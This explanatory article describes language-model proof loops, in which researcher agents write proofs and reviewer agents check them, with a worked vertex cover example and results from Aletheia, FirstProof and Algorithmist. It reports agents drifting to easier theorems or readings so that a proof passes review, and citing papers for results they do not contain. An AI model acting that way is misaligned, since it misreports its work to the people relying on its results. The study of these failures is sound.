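# Researcher and reviewer loops of language-model agents for producing proofs: how they are built and how they fail

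## How a researcher and reviewer loop works

A researcher and reviewer loop uses language-model agents to try to produce a correct mathematical proof. Here, an agent is a language model that a program calls with standing instructions and often with tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. One agent, the researcher, writes a theorem and its proof. Another, the reviewer, checks the proof for errors. The researcher revises its work in response, and the two continue until the reviewer accepts the proof or the run reaches a limit. Research groups built several such systems in 2026, some for theoretical computer science, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can and cannot do.

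The loop includes a second agent, the reviewer, because language models write fluent proofs with gaps in them. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, sampled their system's first drafts of olympiad solutions and judged the overall quality "pretty low". Most loops work on natural-language proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose, which only a reader can check, whereas a program can check a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, step by step. The reviewer serves as the reader, but it is also a language model and can miss the same gaps.

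### What the loop has to produce

A theoretical result about an algorithm has four parts: a problem, an algorithm for it, a guarantee about how the algorithm performs, and a proof of the guarantee. In the vertex cover problem, for example, the input is a graph, which consists of points called vertices and edges that each connect two of them. The goal is to find the smallest vertex cover, which is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. The problem is NP-hard, so few researchers expect any algorithm to solve it exactly on all graphs in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size.

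So computer scientists settle for covers that are provably not much too large. The approximation ratio, as Oveis Gharan (2018), in *Approximation Algorithms*, defines it, is the cost of the algorithm's solution divided by the cost of the best solution, in the worst case. An algorithm ALG has ratio at most α if

ALG(I) ≤ α · OPT(I) for every input I,

where OPT(I) is the size of the smallest cover. "Every input" is the hard part. A single bad graph refutes the guarantee, and a million good ones do not establish it. The proof also has to compare ALG with an optimum that nobody knows how to compute, so it needs some indirect way to show that OPT cannot be small.

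Any of the four parts can go wrong. For example, the researcher may correctly prove a weaker guarantee than the task asked for, and a reviewer who reads only the proof will not notice.

### The parts of the loop

Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, describe about the plainest version. In round i the researcher submits a proof P<sub>i</sub>. The reviewer either accepts it or returns evidence of a fault together with its position in the proof, and both go to the researcher along with P<sub>i</sub> for round i + 1. After N rounds the run ends, with or without a proof. Their two agents are the same model, GPT-5 with a Python interpreter, and differ only in their instructions. With a lasting record of objections added, the loop looks like this:

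```
input: statement T, round limit N
proof  = none
record = empty

for round = 1 to N:
    proof      = researcher(T, proof, record)
    objections = reviewer(T, proof)     # place, evidence, severity
    record     = update(record, objections)
    if stopping_rule(record):
        return proof

return "no proof found", record
```

Some papers call the researcher agent the prover, author or generator, and the reviewer agent the critic or verifier. The orchestrator is the agent or program that calls these two and decides which works next, on which version and with which objections. A round is one pass of writing or revising, followed by a review.

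An objection is a specific defect that the reviewer claims to have found at a particular place in the proof. "The argument is unconvincing" does not qualify, because the researcher cannot act on it. Huang and Yang sort objections into critical errors, which break the chain of reasoning, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may well be true but the argument for it is incomplete. They instruct their reviewer not to repair either kind of defect. After a critical error, it skips every step that depends on the error and checks the rest. After a gap, it assumes the disputed conclusion is true and continues checking, so that it can still find later errors.

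The record is part of the research state, a larger body of notes that passes from round to round and can hold drafts, lemmas (auxiliary results), failed attempts and open objections. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents Rethlas, a system built around the same two roles. The researcher in Rethlas writes examples, counterexamples and plans into a working memory and queries it later. Reviewers may or may not see such notes. A stateful reviewer remembers earlier rounds, while a fresh reviewer sees only the problem and the current proof.

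The stopping rule is the condition that ends the loop, such as approval by all reviewers, a round limit or a spent budget. The loop can end in error by accepting a proof that is wrong, incomplete or of a different statement (a false acceptance), or by rejecting a correct proof (a false rejection).

### Three rounds on vertex cover

Suppose the task is to find a polynomial-time algorithm that, for every graph, returns a vertex cover at most twice as large as the smallest. The following exchange is invented, but the mathematics is standard.

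In round 1, the researcher proposes a greedy rule that takes the vertex with the most remaining edges, deletes it along with those edges, and repeats until no edge remains. The proof compares greedy with an optimal cover. Whenever greedy takes a vertex v, some vertex of the optimal cover still has edges left, and v has at least as many. The researcher charges v to that optimal vertex, argues that each optimal vertex receives at most two charges, and concludes that greedy takes at most twice as many vertices as the optimal cover.

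Everything there is true except the last sentence, which is given without an argument. The reviewer responds by building a graph, where a more cautious reviewer could record a justification gap and ask for more detail. The graph has 16 vertices on the left. For each i from 2 to 16, the reviewer adds ⌊16/i⌋ vertices on the right (16/i rounded down), each adjacent to i left vertices. Right vertices added for the same i share no neighbours. This gives 8 right vertices for i = 2, 5 for i = 3, 4 for i = 4, 3 for i = 5, 2 each for i = 6, 7 and 8, and 1 each for i = 9 to 16, for a total of 34.

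A left vertex has at most one neighbour for each value of i, so it has at most 15 edges. The right vertex for i = 16 has 16 edges, so greedy takes it first. Greedy keeps choosing right vertices, because once only the groups up to i remain, a left vertex has at most i − 1 edges and a right vertex in group i has i. It therefore takes all 34 right vertices, although the 16 left vertices would have covered every edge. The ratio is 34/16, or 2.125. Since at most 16 optimal vertices receive 34 charges, at least one of them receives three or more, which contradicts the unsupported sentence.

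| Objection | Place | Defect | Status after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "at most two charges" | False: greedy takes 34 vertices where 16 suffice | Open, critical |

Small tests would not have exposed this. With 15 left vertices the same recipe gives 30 on the right, a ratio of exactly 2, and all smaller versions stay within the bound. The ratio grows steadily in larger versions. Oveis Gharan uses the same family to show that greedy's ratio can grow like log n for n left vertices, so the claim would still be false with any other constant in place of 2. Hemaspaandra, Rothe and Spakowski (2005), in *Recognizing When Heuristics Can Approximate Minimum Vertex Covers...*, take a version of the example from a textbook by Papadimitriou and Steiglitz and credit the logarithmic bound to work by Johnson, Lovász and Chvátal in the 1970s. A reviewer agent might well recall the example rather than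 invent it, which works equally well here but would not on a new problem. The researcher can also search for counterexamples before review. In Rethlas this is one of the researcher's listed skills, for use when a claim looks fragile.

In round 2, the researcher submits a new theorem, which says that on graphs where every vertex has at most three edges, the greedy cover is at most twice the size of the optimal one. The proof gives each edge a weight of 1/d, where d is the number of edges removed by the same greedy choice, so the weights add up to the size of the greedy cover. While a vertex of the optimal cover has j edges left, the greedy choice removes at least j edges, so the next edge that vertex loses has weight at most 1/j. The weights of its edges therefore add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6. Every edge touches some vertex of the optimal cover, so the greedy cover is at most 11/6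 times the size of the optimal one, which is below the claimed factor of 2.

This proof is correct but useless for the task, which covers every graph. The counterexample has vertices with up to 16 edges, and the new hypothesis excludes it. The method already fails at four edges per vertex, where the sum is 25/12, which is above 2. Such a move from the stated problem to an easier or different one is objective drift. The researcher has an incentive to drift because narrowing the theorem resolves the objection faster than finding a better idea. A reviewer that receives only the new theorem and its proof will find no error and accept, so the loop ends in a false acceptance even though all the mathematics is correct. The reviewer has to compare the theorem with the original task. A fresh reviewer can do this as long as the orchestrator gives it the task in its original wording.

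| Objection | Place | Defect | Status after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "at most two charges" | False: greedy takes 34 vertices where 16 suffice | Open: avoided, not answered |
| 2 | Statement of the theorem | Adds a limit of three edges per vertex that the task does not contain | Open, critical |

In round 3, the researcher abandons the greedy algorithm. The new algorithm picks any edge that the cover does not yet touch, adds both endpoints to the cover, and repeats until no such edge remains. The output is a cover because the algorithm stops only when every edge has an endpoint in it. The chosen edges form a maximal matching, so no two of them share an endpoint. If the algorithm chose k edges, the output therefore has 2k vertices. Any cover must contain an endpoint of each chosen edge, and these endpoints are all different, so OPT ≥ k. Hence ALG = 2k ≤ 2 · OPT.

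| Objection | Place | Defect | Status after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "at most two charges" | False: greedy takes 34 vertices where 16 suffice | Closed: algorithm and argument withdrawn |
| 2 | Statement of the theorem | Adds a limit of three edges per vertex | Closed: theorem covers every graph |
| 3 | End of the proof | No word on running time | Minor gap: each step covers at least one new edge |

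If the stopping rule blocks only on critical errors and major gaps, the loop ends here with a correct result. If it blocks on any objection, the researcher gets a fourth round to add one sentence. Severity can be hard to judge. *Greedy Approximation Algorithms* (2026), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, gives essentially this proof but twice prints the key inequality backwards, as α · OPT ≤ ALG. The reversed inequality is false, but the rest of the argument is correct and a student could easily fix the mistake. Huang and Yang similarly noticed that the errors their reviewer labels critical are not always critical, though they almost always need some revision.

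Round 3 dropped the algorithm from round 1 without drifting from the task, which asked for any algorithm with the guarantee. If the task had asked for a proof that greedy achieves factor 2, the right outcome would have been the refutation in round 1, and a loop that can return only proofs could not have returned it.

A reviewer can also ask for too much. If it insisted on a factor of 1.9 here, the loop would run until the budget was gone. This algorithm can't guarantee a factor below 2, because on a square it takes all four corners when two opposite ones suffice. No other polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller constant either, unless P = NP. An internal OpenAI model proved this hardness result in September 2026, in a paper listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026).

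### How stopping rules shape errors

A calculation with illustrative rates shows how much depends on the stopping rule. Suppose a reviewer passes a flawed proof 5% of the time and a correct proof 90% of the time, and that all reviews are independent.

| Approvals required | Flawed proof passes in one round | Flawed proof passes at least once in ten rounds | Correct proof passes in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
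| One | 5% | 40% | 90% |
| Two | 0.25% | 2.5% | 81% |
| Five | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | 59% |

The 40% is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, the chance that a reviewer with a 5% error rate approves at least one of ten flawed proofs. The loop stops at the first approval, so a single error is enough for a flawed proof to be accepted. More rounds give the researcher more time to find a proof but also give the reviewer more chances to approve a flawed one. Requiring a second approval cuts the risk to about 2.5%.

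As the last column shows, five reviewers who each pass a correct proof 90% of the time will all pass it only 59% of the time, since 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59. The researcher can partly offset this by resubmitting, because a correct proof submitted three times without changes has about a 93% chance of unanimous approval at least once. But a rejection normally triggers a rewrite, which can break a correct proof.

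An acceptance is also less reliable on open problems than on exercises, because fewer of the drafts are correct. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of flawed ones. If half the drafts are correct, about 95% of the proofs accepted after a single approval are right. If only one draft in a hundred is correct, that share falls to about 15%, and requiring two independent approvals raises it to about 77%.

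The weak assumption here is that reviews are independent. Le Duc and Liberti use one model in both roles, and so do Ju and colleagues by default, with GPT-5.4. Suppose the 5% consists of flaws that no copy of the model can detect. Then a second copy catches none of them, and the risk over ten different flawed proofs stays at 40% however many approvals are required. Real loops presumably fall between this case and full independence. The rate may also rise during a run, because the researcher keeps repairing the flaws the reviewer detects, leaving a growing share that it can't detect.

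### Where the design came from

The loop resembles two earlier methods. In self-critique, a model comments on its own attempt and tries again, as in Reflexion (2023). In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Both methods have models re-examine their work, but neither makes that check independent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for research, warns that self-critique, search and memory do not by themselves guarantee that a claim has been checked. Copies in a debate can also settle on a shared mistake because none of them is assigned to find errors, whereas a dedicated reviewer has that job even when it is the same model as the researcher.

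In 2025, Huang and Yang combined the pieces into a six-step pipeline for proofs and tested it on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems that require full proofs. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it. A reviewer then writes a bug report, and an optional step checks the report and removes mistaken objections. The model revises the solution and the reviewer checks it again, until the pipeline accepts the solution or stops without one. The early improvement step is there because Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models they used, could use at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning per query. It almost always used them all on the first draft and needed a second query to finish.

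The loop accepts a solution only if five reviews of it all find no problems. At the illustrative rates above, that rule would send back 41% of correct proofs at each attempt. Huang and Yang accept the risk of false alarms but reduce it in two ways. An optional step checks the bug report, and an instruction tells a researcher that disagrees with an objection to rewrite the passage to prevent the same misunderstanding. They compare this to an author who answers a mistaken referee by making the paper clearer. They give no error rates for the reviewer, but their impression from long use is that it seldom misses critical errors and sometimes objects to steps that no mathematician would call gaps.

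The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. (The paper gives this as 85.7%, but five sixths is 83.3%.) In the baseline, run by the evaluation group MathArena, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked its own best. The models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. Huang and Yang attribute the gap to the pipeline, but some of it could come from the amount of computation, since they ran the pipeline repeatedly and every run involves many calls to the model. MathArena later tested the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human participants, while the model alone scored 57.7%. This is better evidence than the olympiad result because the contest took place after the code was public and outsiders ran the test.

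Le Duc and Liberti also report that their loop solved five of the six olympiad problems, which have known solutions and experienced graders. They then ran it on 66 open conjectures in number theory and say it settled almost a third. Their paper opens with a warning that none of its proofs should be considered correct yet. The loop had accepted them, but human experts had not finished reading them, and formalizing them in Lean was taking much longer than planned.

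## Aletheia: three roles tested on 700 open problems

Le Duc and Liberti's loop accepted proofs of open conjectures faster than people could check them. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran a larger system, Aletheia, on 700 open problems, and this time mathematicians graded the proofs it accepted. They found that more than two thirds of those they could grade were fundamentally flawed.

### Generator, verifier and reviser

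Aletheia runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini model that spends extra computation on reasoning and explores several ideas in parallel. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, split the researcher's job between a generator, which writes solutions, and a reviser, which repairs them. The reviewer, which they call the verifier, decides which of the two works next. In the flowchart in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), Aletheia outputs a solution if the reviewer finds it correct. A solution that needs minor fixes goes to the reviser and then back to the reviewer. If the solution is critically flawed, the generator starts again.

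In the vertex cover example, the missing sentence on running time would go to the reviser, while the counterexample to greedy would make the generator start again. Starting again makes the system less likely to patch a broken idea by narrowing the theorem, as the researcher did in round 2. The loop ends when the reviewer approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. If it reaches the limit, Aletheia reports "No solution found". Sometimes it runs out of time and returns nothing.

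The reviewer is a separate step because the model detects flaws in a finished solution that it missed while writing it. Feng and colleagues found that this happens when they separate the solution from the reasoning that produced it and add suitable instructions. They suggest two explanations but don't choose between them. Training may reward guessing or bluffing, or a long chain of reasoning may misleadingly make the model assign a higher probability to a wrong answer while the chain is in its context.

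On 30 olympiad-style problems graded by humans, Aletheia scored 93%, while Deep Think alone scored at most about 90%. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia scored roughly 46% and Deep Think alone 38%. Both comparisons are between the whole system and the bare model, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to the reviewer rather than the restarts and the extra instructions.

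The PhD-level exercises also show why it is useful for a system to return nothing. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of them, and more than 82% of its answers were correct. If it had answered every question and got the same number right, more than half of its answers would have been wrong. People to read the proofs are scarce, and Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would give up some solved problems to get fewer wrong answers.

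### What happened to the 700 problems

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then labeled "open" on a website that collects questions posed by Paul Erdős, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom started the site in 2023, and at the time of the study it listed 1,179 problems, 483 of them as solved. "Open" on this site means roughly that somebody looked for a published solution and did not find one.

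| Stage | Number | Share of gradable solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 | |
| Solutions that passed its own review | 212 | |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 | |
| Gradable solutions | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct only under an unintended reading | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

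The grading had two stages. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant area, first narrowed the pool to 27 candidates, working quickly at the risk of some unreliable judgments. Specialists then studied those candidates closely and asked outside experts about their novelty. The paper credits 18 of its 24 authors with mathematical contributions.

The 50 solutions in the third group from the bottom of the funnel are valid proofs, often trivial ones, of something Erdős did not mean to ask. Most of these misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site fixes its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia, which would, for example, confuse two operations that are both called convolution. A reviewer can catch objective drift by comparing the theorem with the task, but that fails when the task itself is ambiguous. In their other paper, Feng and colleagues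 attribute some of the misreadings to the model's tendency to choose whichever reading is easiest to answer, even when an expert would see at once that nobody intended it. Both explanations can be true, but the missing conventions are easier to fix than the model's tendency.

Sometimes the problem statement was wrong. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem listed as number 75, but outside experts then pointed out that the listed version was not the intended question. The site had copied it accurately from a paper in which Erdős had misstated the problem.

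For five of the nine known results, Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution. For the other four it produced its own proof, and people later found an earlier one. Problem 1089, for instance, had an answer in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known about the question. Feng and colleagues searched the logs and saw no sign that Aletheia had copied these four solutions, but they could not rule out that the model had absorbed them in training. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". Their count of new solutions once stood at nine and fell to four, entirely because of the literature and not because of mathematical errors. (The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives five new and eight known, probably from an earlier version of the paper.)

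Searching for earlier solutions took more work than checking the proofs. Others skipped this search and missed earlier solutions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced a solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025, made with GPT-5.2. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had already identified it as solved.

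Of the four new solutions, two settle a problem completely and two answer one part of a problem with several parts. The experts judged that none would make a research paper on its own and that some are at the level of student exercises. The most interesting solution, to problem 1051, led to a generalization that people and AI worked out together. Problem 1051 also shows that a grade can depend on the grader. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's first solution, and four accepted it. The fifth rejected it because one step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without naming any. They still disagreed after arguing about it, so the paper prints the output of another run.

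### Why errors filled the accepted pile

As the earlier calculation showed for single drafts, an acceptance means less when few drafts are correct. The same holds for whole runs over many problems. Suppose a loop correctly solves a share s of the problems and accepts a wrong solution on a share f of the rest. Then the share of accepted solutions that are right is

s / (s + (1 − s) · f).

With 700 problems and f fixed at an illustrative 5%, the result depends heavily on s:

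| Problems solved correctly | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | about 18 | 95% |
| 70 | about 32 | 69% |
| 13 | about 34 | 27% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. The number of errors barely doubles from the first row to the last, while the number of correct solutions falls by a factor of 27. The same base-rate effect makes most positive results false when doctors screen for a rare disease.

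Aletheia's actual error rate was well above 5%. It gave a technically correct solution to 63 problems and a flawed one to 137 of the remaining 637, or about 22%. That rate is for whole runs, each of which contains many reviews. If each run had ten rounds, a reviewer that passed only 2.4% of flawed proofs would produce the same rate, since 1 − 0.976<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.22. Ten is only an illustration, and the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. A reviewer could therefore catch more than 97% of flawed proofs in a test on single proofs and still give this result on the Erdős problems.

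The standard is stricter if solutions to misread problems count as errors, as they should for anyone who wants the original question answered. Aletheia solved 13 problems as intended. For at least nine in ten of its accepted solutions to be right, it could have accepted a wrong solution to at most one of the other 687 problems.

The review still helped. It spared the mathematicians 488 problems and raised the share of solutions that answered the intended question from under 2% of the 700 problems to 6.5% of the gradable solutions. But the mathematicians had to grade about 15 solutions for each one that answered the intended question, and 50 for each new one. Nobody graded the drafts that Aletheia's reviewer rejected, so the rate of false rejection is unknown, and some of those drafts may be correct proofs.

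Base rates don't fully explain the difference between these results and those on the olympiad-style problems, where 96% of Aletheia's answers were correct. The olympiad runs also used a newer model, and short proofs that use school-level theorems are presumably easier to check than arguments that rely on research papers.

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's much larger release of October 2026, which contained results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems given to an internal model. If the model had also produced an accepted but wrong paper for 5% of the remaining problems, there would have been about 180 such papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs after four days, which suggests a far lower rate. The complete Lean proofs that came with 42% of the results helped, but four days is a short time to find mistakes in the others.

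### The first FirstProof batch

In February 2026, Feng, Jung and colleagues (*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, 2026) tested Aletheia with newer models on FirstProof, a set of ten problems that came up in the research of professional mathematicians, who had solved them but not yet published the solutions. They pasted in the problems unchanged and ran Aletheia twice, once on a model from that month and once on one from January. No one helped it during either run.

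| Problem | Run A (February model) | Run B (January model) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | No solution | No solution |

The headline result of six out of ten counts the better of two runs for each problem, which the team chose using its own expertise. Individually, the runs solved four and five problems. Nine of the 12 submitted solutions (75%) were correct, meaning publishable after minor revisions, a large improvement on the Erdős study. The organisers did not grade this batch, as *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains, and made only the next one a formal benchmark. DeepMind therefore found its own graders, some of whom had ties to Google.

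Before submission, Deep Think also checked every solution. It was instructed to act as a journal reviewer, go through the proof line by line and judge it correct, wrong or fixable. It rejected a solution to problem 3 that had passed Aletheia's own review, but let through the three solutions that experts later faulted.

On problem 7, the check rated run A's proof fixable, so the model revised it, but the fatal error survived the revision. The proof relies on the claim that the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, must be even if a symmetry of order two moves every point of the space. This claim requires certain finiteness conditions, which the proof never establishes. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which used the proof to test a different reviewer, describes the error as highly concealed. GPT-5.4, the model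 behind that reviewer, had difficulty stating a precise refutation, and other questionable points easily diverted it from the real error. To make the test fair, the researchers removed a second argument and added an assumption that specialists take for granted. A reviewer built on another company's model may therefore have missed this error too.

Problem 7 also took by far the most computation, more than ten times as much as anything Aletheia had done before. The generator took longer to produce a candidate and needed more exchanges with the reviewer to get one approved, so the reviewer had the most chances to make a mistake on the hardest problem. Run B's proof of it was correct, and DeepMind considers it the only one of the six solutions publishable on its own.

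The four problems with no answer required no work from the graders. First Proof (2026) reports that its scoring later favored missing answers over wrong ones, with its third batch, in October 2026, deducting points only for the latter. The best system solved nine of the ten problems.

### Weaknesses and later progress

Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia makes more errors than human experts, even with its reviewer. Search tools stopped it from inventing papers, but it can still cite a real paper for a theorem the paper doesn't contain, which a reviewer would notice only by opening the paper. For example, it credited a "classical result" to a 1976 article by Galambos that contains no such result.

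They also describe Aletheia's successes as rare and mostly short, and attribute them more to technical skill or wide knowledge than to creativity. Aletheia contributed to several papers. It worked out one on arithmetic geometry without human help, and it sharpened a bound used to analyse an algorithm for planning under uncertainty. But these papers came from a wider effort that made no progress on most problems, so they are weak evidence of how often the system succeeds.

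To see what the loop added, the team gave Deep Think alone the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved as intended. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice the computation. The comparison probably favors Aletheia, because it excludes any problem that Deep Think could have solved and Aletheia could not.

The Erdős study used a November 2025 version of Gemini 3, which Feng and colleagues call substantially weaker than the January 2026 model. They concluded that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. That was fair for those problems, but AI can now resolve harder ones. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same month, a DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean resolved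 nine of 353 Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine reports that by August, Bloom's list had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

Bloom then helped to build a harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). It turns the most interesting open problems on the list into 68 conjectures, which a system has to prove or disprove in Lean. Within a budget of $300 per conjecture, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none. With repeated attempts and more money, Astra resolved five. The five include a disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture that if every subset of n positive whole numbers has a different sum, the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>.

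## Algorithmist: the roles and the tracking of objections

Most of the solutions that Aletheia's reviewer wrongly passed had mathematical errors, but others answered the wrong question or repeated a known result. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), by Janardhan Kulkarni of Microsoft, describes Algorithmist, a system in which different reviewers check for these different faults, in imitation of peer review at journals and conferences. Algorithmist designs algorithms with provable guarantees, and it has to deliver both a research paper with proofs and a program that matches them. Kulkarni tried it on private data analysis and on clustering (sorting data points into groups). The proofs are in natural language, so the reviewers' approval makes them more reliable but doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

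Algorithmist often has to choose its own theorem, whereas Aletheia received a fixed problem each time. For the privacy work, Kulkarni asked for better algorithms with a valid privacy proof and gave no hints about what to improve. The reviewers therefore have to judge not only the proof but also whether the theorem is new and strong enough to matter, and whether the program computes what the theorem describes.

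### Ten roles

| Role | Reads | Writes | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory researcher | Source paper, current draft, last reviews | Theorems and proofs | Plausible methods without a proof |
| Implementation researcher | The theoretical design | Pseudocode, experiments, code | Theory that nobody can run |
| Theory reviewer | Current paper | Report on correctness | Gaps, hidden assumptions, missing cases |
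| Novelty reviewer | The result and known techniques | Report on originality | Standard ideas in new packaging |
| Code reviewer | Code and the stated algorithm | Report on the program | Code that departs from the algorithm |
| Alignment reviewer | The result and the original problem | Report on relevance | Objective drift |
| Stress-test reviewer | The proposed algorithm | Difficult inputs, counterexamples | Claims that hold only on ordinary inputs |
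| Meta reviewer | All the reviews | Decision and ranked list of revisions | Scattered or contradictory feedback |
| Aha Catalyst | Not specified | New ways to look at the problem | Endless polishing of one idea |
| Orchestrator | Drafts, reviews, open objections | Assignments and revision briefs | Work on outdated or forgotten material |

Kulkarni published partial instructions for only two of these roles, the theory researcher and the theory reviewer. The other rows are based on his general descriptions.

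Algorithmist splits the researcher role in two because proving and building go wrong in opposite ways. Without an agent dedicated to proofs, a system tends to drift toward methods that look sensible but have no justification. Theory alone can leave out values that a program needs, since a proof may establish that a suitable constant exists without giving its value. Writing the program can also reveal an assumption that is easy to miss in the proof. For example, one of Algorithmist's clustering theorems guarantees privacy only if every data point lies in a region declared in advance. According to the paper Algorithmist wrote about this theorem, a program that calculates its privacy settings from the region must check every point or move stray points inside, or the theorem does not apply to it.

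The five reviewers divide the work by type of fault. Kulkarni compares the theory reviewer, which checks that a proof covers every case, to a software tester who checks that the tests cover every branch of a program. The stress-test reviewer tries to refute the claim, without necessarily following the argument. In the vertex cover example, the theory reviewer would have objected to the unsupported sentence about two charges, and the stress-test reviewer would have looked for the graph on which the greedy algorithm takes 34 vertices instead of 16.

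The novelty reviewer exists because a language model can produce polished work with nothing new in it. Kulkarni does not say how this reviewer searches the literature. This omission matters because, in the Erdős study, searching the literature took more work than checking the proofs.

The alignment reviewer's job is less clear than the table suggests. Kulkarni says it checks for objective drift by comparing the result with the original problem. But the theory researcher's instructions mention the alignment report only for runs that develop both a paper and code, and only in connection with whether the two agree. When Algorithmist works on theory alone, the instructions list reports from the theory reviewer, the novelty reviewer and a "skeptical reviewer". Kulkarni's description doesn't include this last role, though it may be the stress-test reviewer under another name. So it is unclear who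 checks for drift when there is no code.

### What specialisation buys

Kulkarni gives three reasons for using several reviewers: the reviewers put more computation into checking, they look for different faults, and their errors should overlap less than those of one model that criticises its own work.

Specialist reviewers can find more types of fault, whereas repeated approvals make a flawed proof less likely to pass. Only one of the five specialists mainly checks whether the proof is correct, so a flawed proof passes about as often as it would with a single reviewer, except when the stress-test reviewer catches the flaw. But the specialists can also notice that a result is already known or that a program is faulty, which five theory reviewers would all ignore. A system could get both benefits by using several reviewers for each type of fault, but it would cost more.

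Kulkarni reports that different reviewers tended to find different faults: gaps in proofs, errors in code, lack of novelty and weak experiments. He gives no counts and did not run the system with a single reviewer for comparison, so the size of the benefit from having several reviewers is unknown.

The roles can also change with the problem. For a problem in discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly one can split a collection of sets, Algorithmist might add a researcher for probabilistic arguments and a reviewer for derandomization, which replaces random choices with fixed ones. A distributed algorithm might get a reviewer for communication costs. For work on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's data barely changes the output, a special reviewer can check how much privacy each step uses and whether the total is right. These choices are sensible, since a general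 reviewer can easily miss a standard mistake in a specialised field. But they are Kulkarni's illustrations, and he does not say which extra roles the actual runs used or how the system decides to create one.

### The meta reviewer and the Aha Catalyst

Like a journal editor, the meta reviewer combines the five reports on a draft, which can contradict one another, repeat the same criticism in different words, or focus on minor problems and omit a major one. It picks out the most serious objections, settles contradictions between reviewers, and decides whether the work can advance or has to go back with a ranked list of revisions.

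This makes the stopping rule more flexible than unanimous approval, because a meta reviewer can dismiss some false alarms. But the meta reviewer can also dismiss a correct objection. That does little harm if the work goes back for revision, because the theory researcher has instructions to read the full reports as well as the revision brief. If the meta reviewer lets the work advance, there may be no later round in which anyone reads the objection.

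The Aha Catalyst takes no part in this cycle of criticism and repair. Kulkarni finds that language models are much better at polishing ideas than at coming up with them, so this agent suggests analogies, reformulations and ways to break up the problem, and writes no detailed proofs or code. It might propose treating a practical bottleneck as a mathematical constraint, or using duality, which turns a minimization into a related maximization. In the vertex cover example, the useful suggestion would have been to stop repairing the greedy algorithm and look at matchings.

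Kulkarni does not say when the catalyst runs or how its ideas reach the researcher, and the researcher's listed inputs include nothing from the catalyst. In Aletheia, a critical flaw automatically sends the work back to the generator for a new attempt. Kulkarni describes no such rule for Algorithmist, and he found that it often tried a local repair rather than a new attempt, even after the reviewers had exposed a flaw.

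### One round, file by file

The agents communicate through files. The two sets of instructions mention these:

```
input/source_paper.tex                   paper to improve
paper/submission.tex                     current draft
revision briefs                          from the orchestrator
reviews/PREV_theory_reviewer.md          reports from the last round
reviews/PREV_novelty_reviewer.md
reviews/PREV_skeptical_reviewer.md
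reviews/PREV_alignment_reviewer.md       useful when there is also code
artifacts/ROUND_theory_researcher.json   researcher's output this round
```

PREV and ROUND presumably stand for round labels that the orchestrator fills in. If so, the reports and the researcher's output get new names each round, while the draft keeps the same name and each revision replaces the last.

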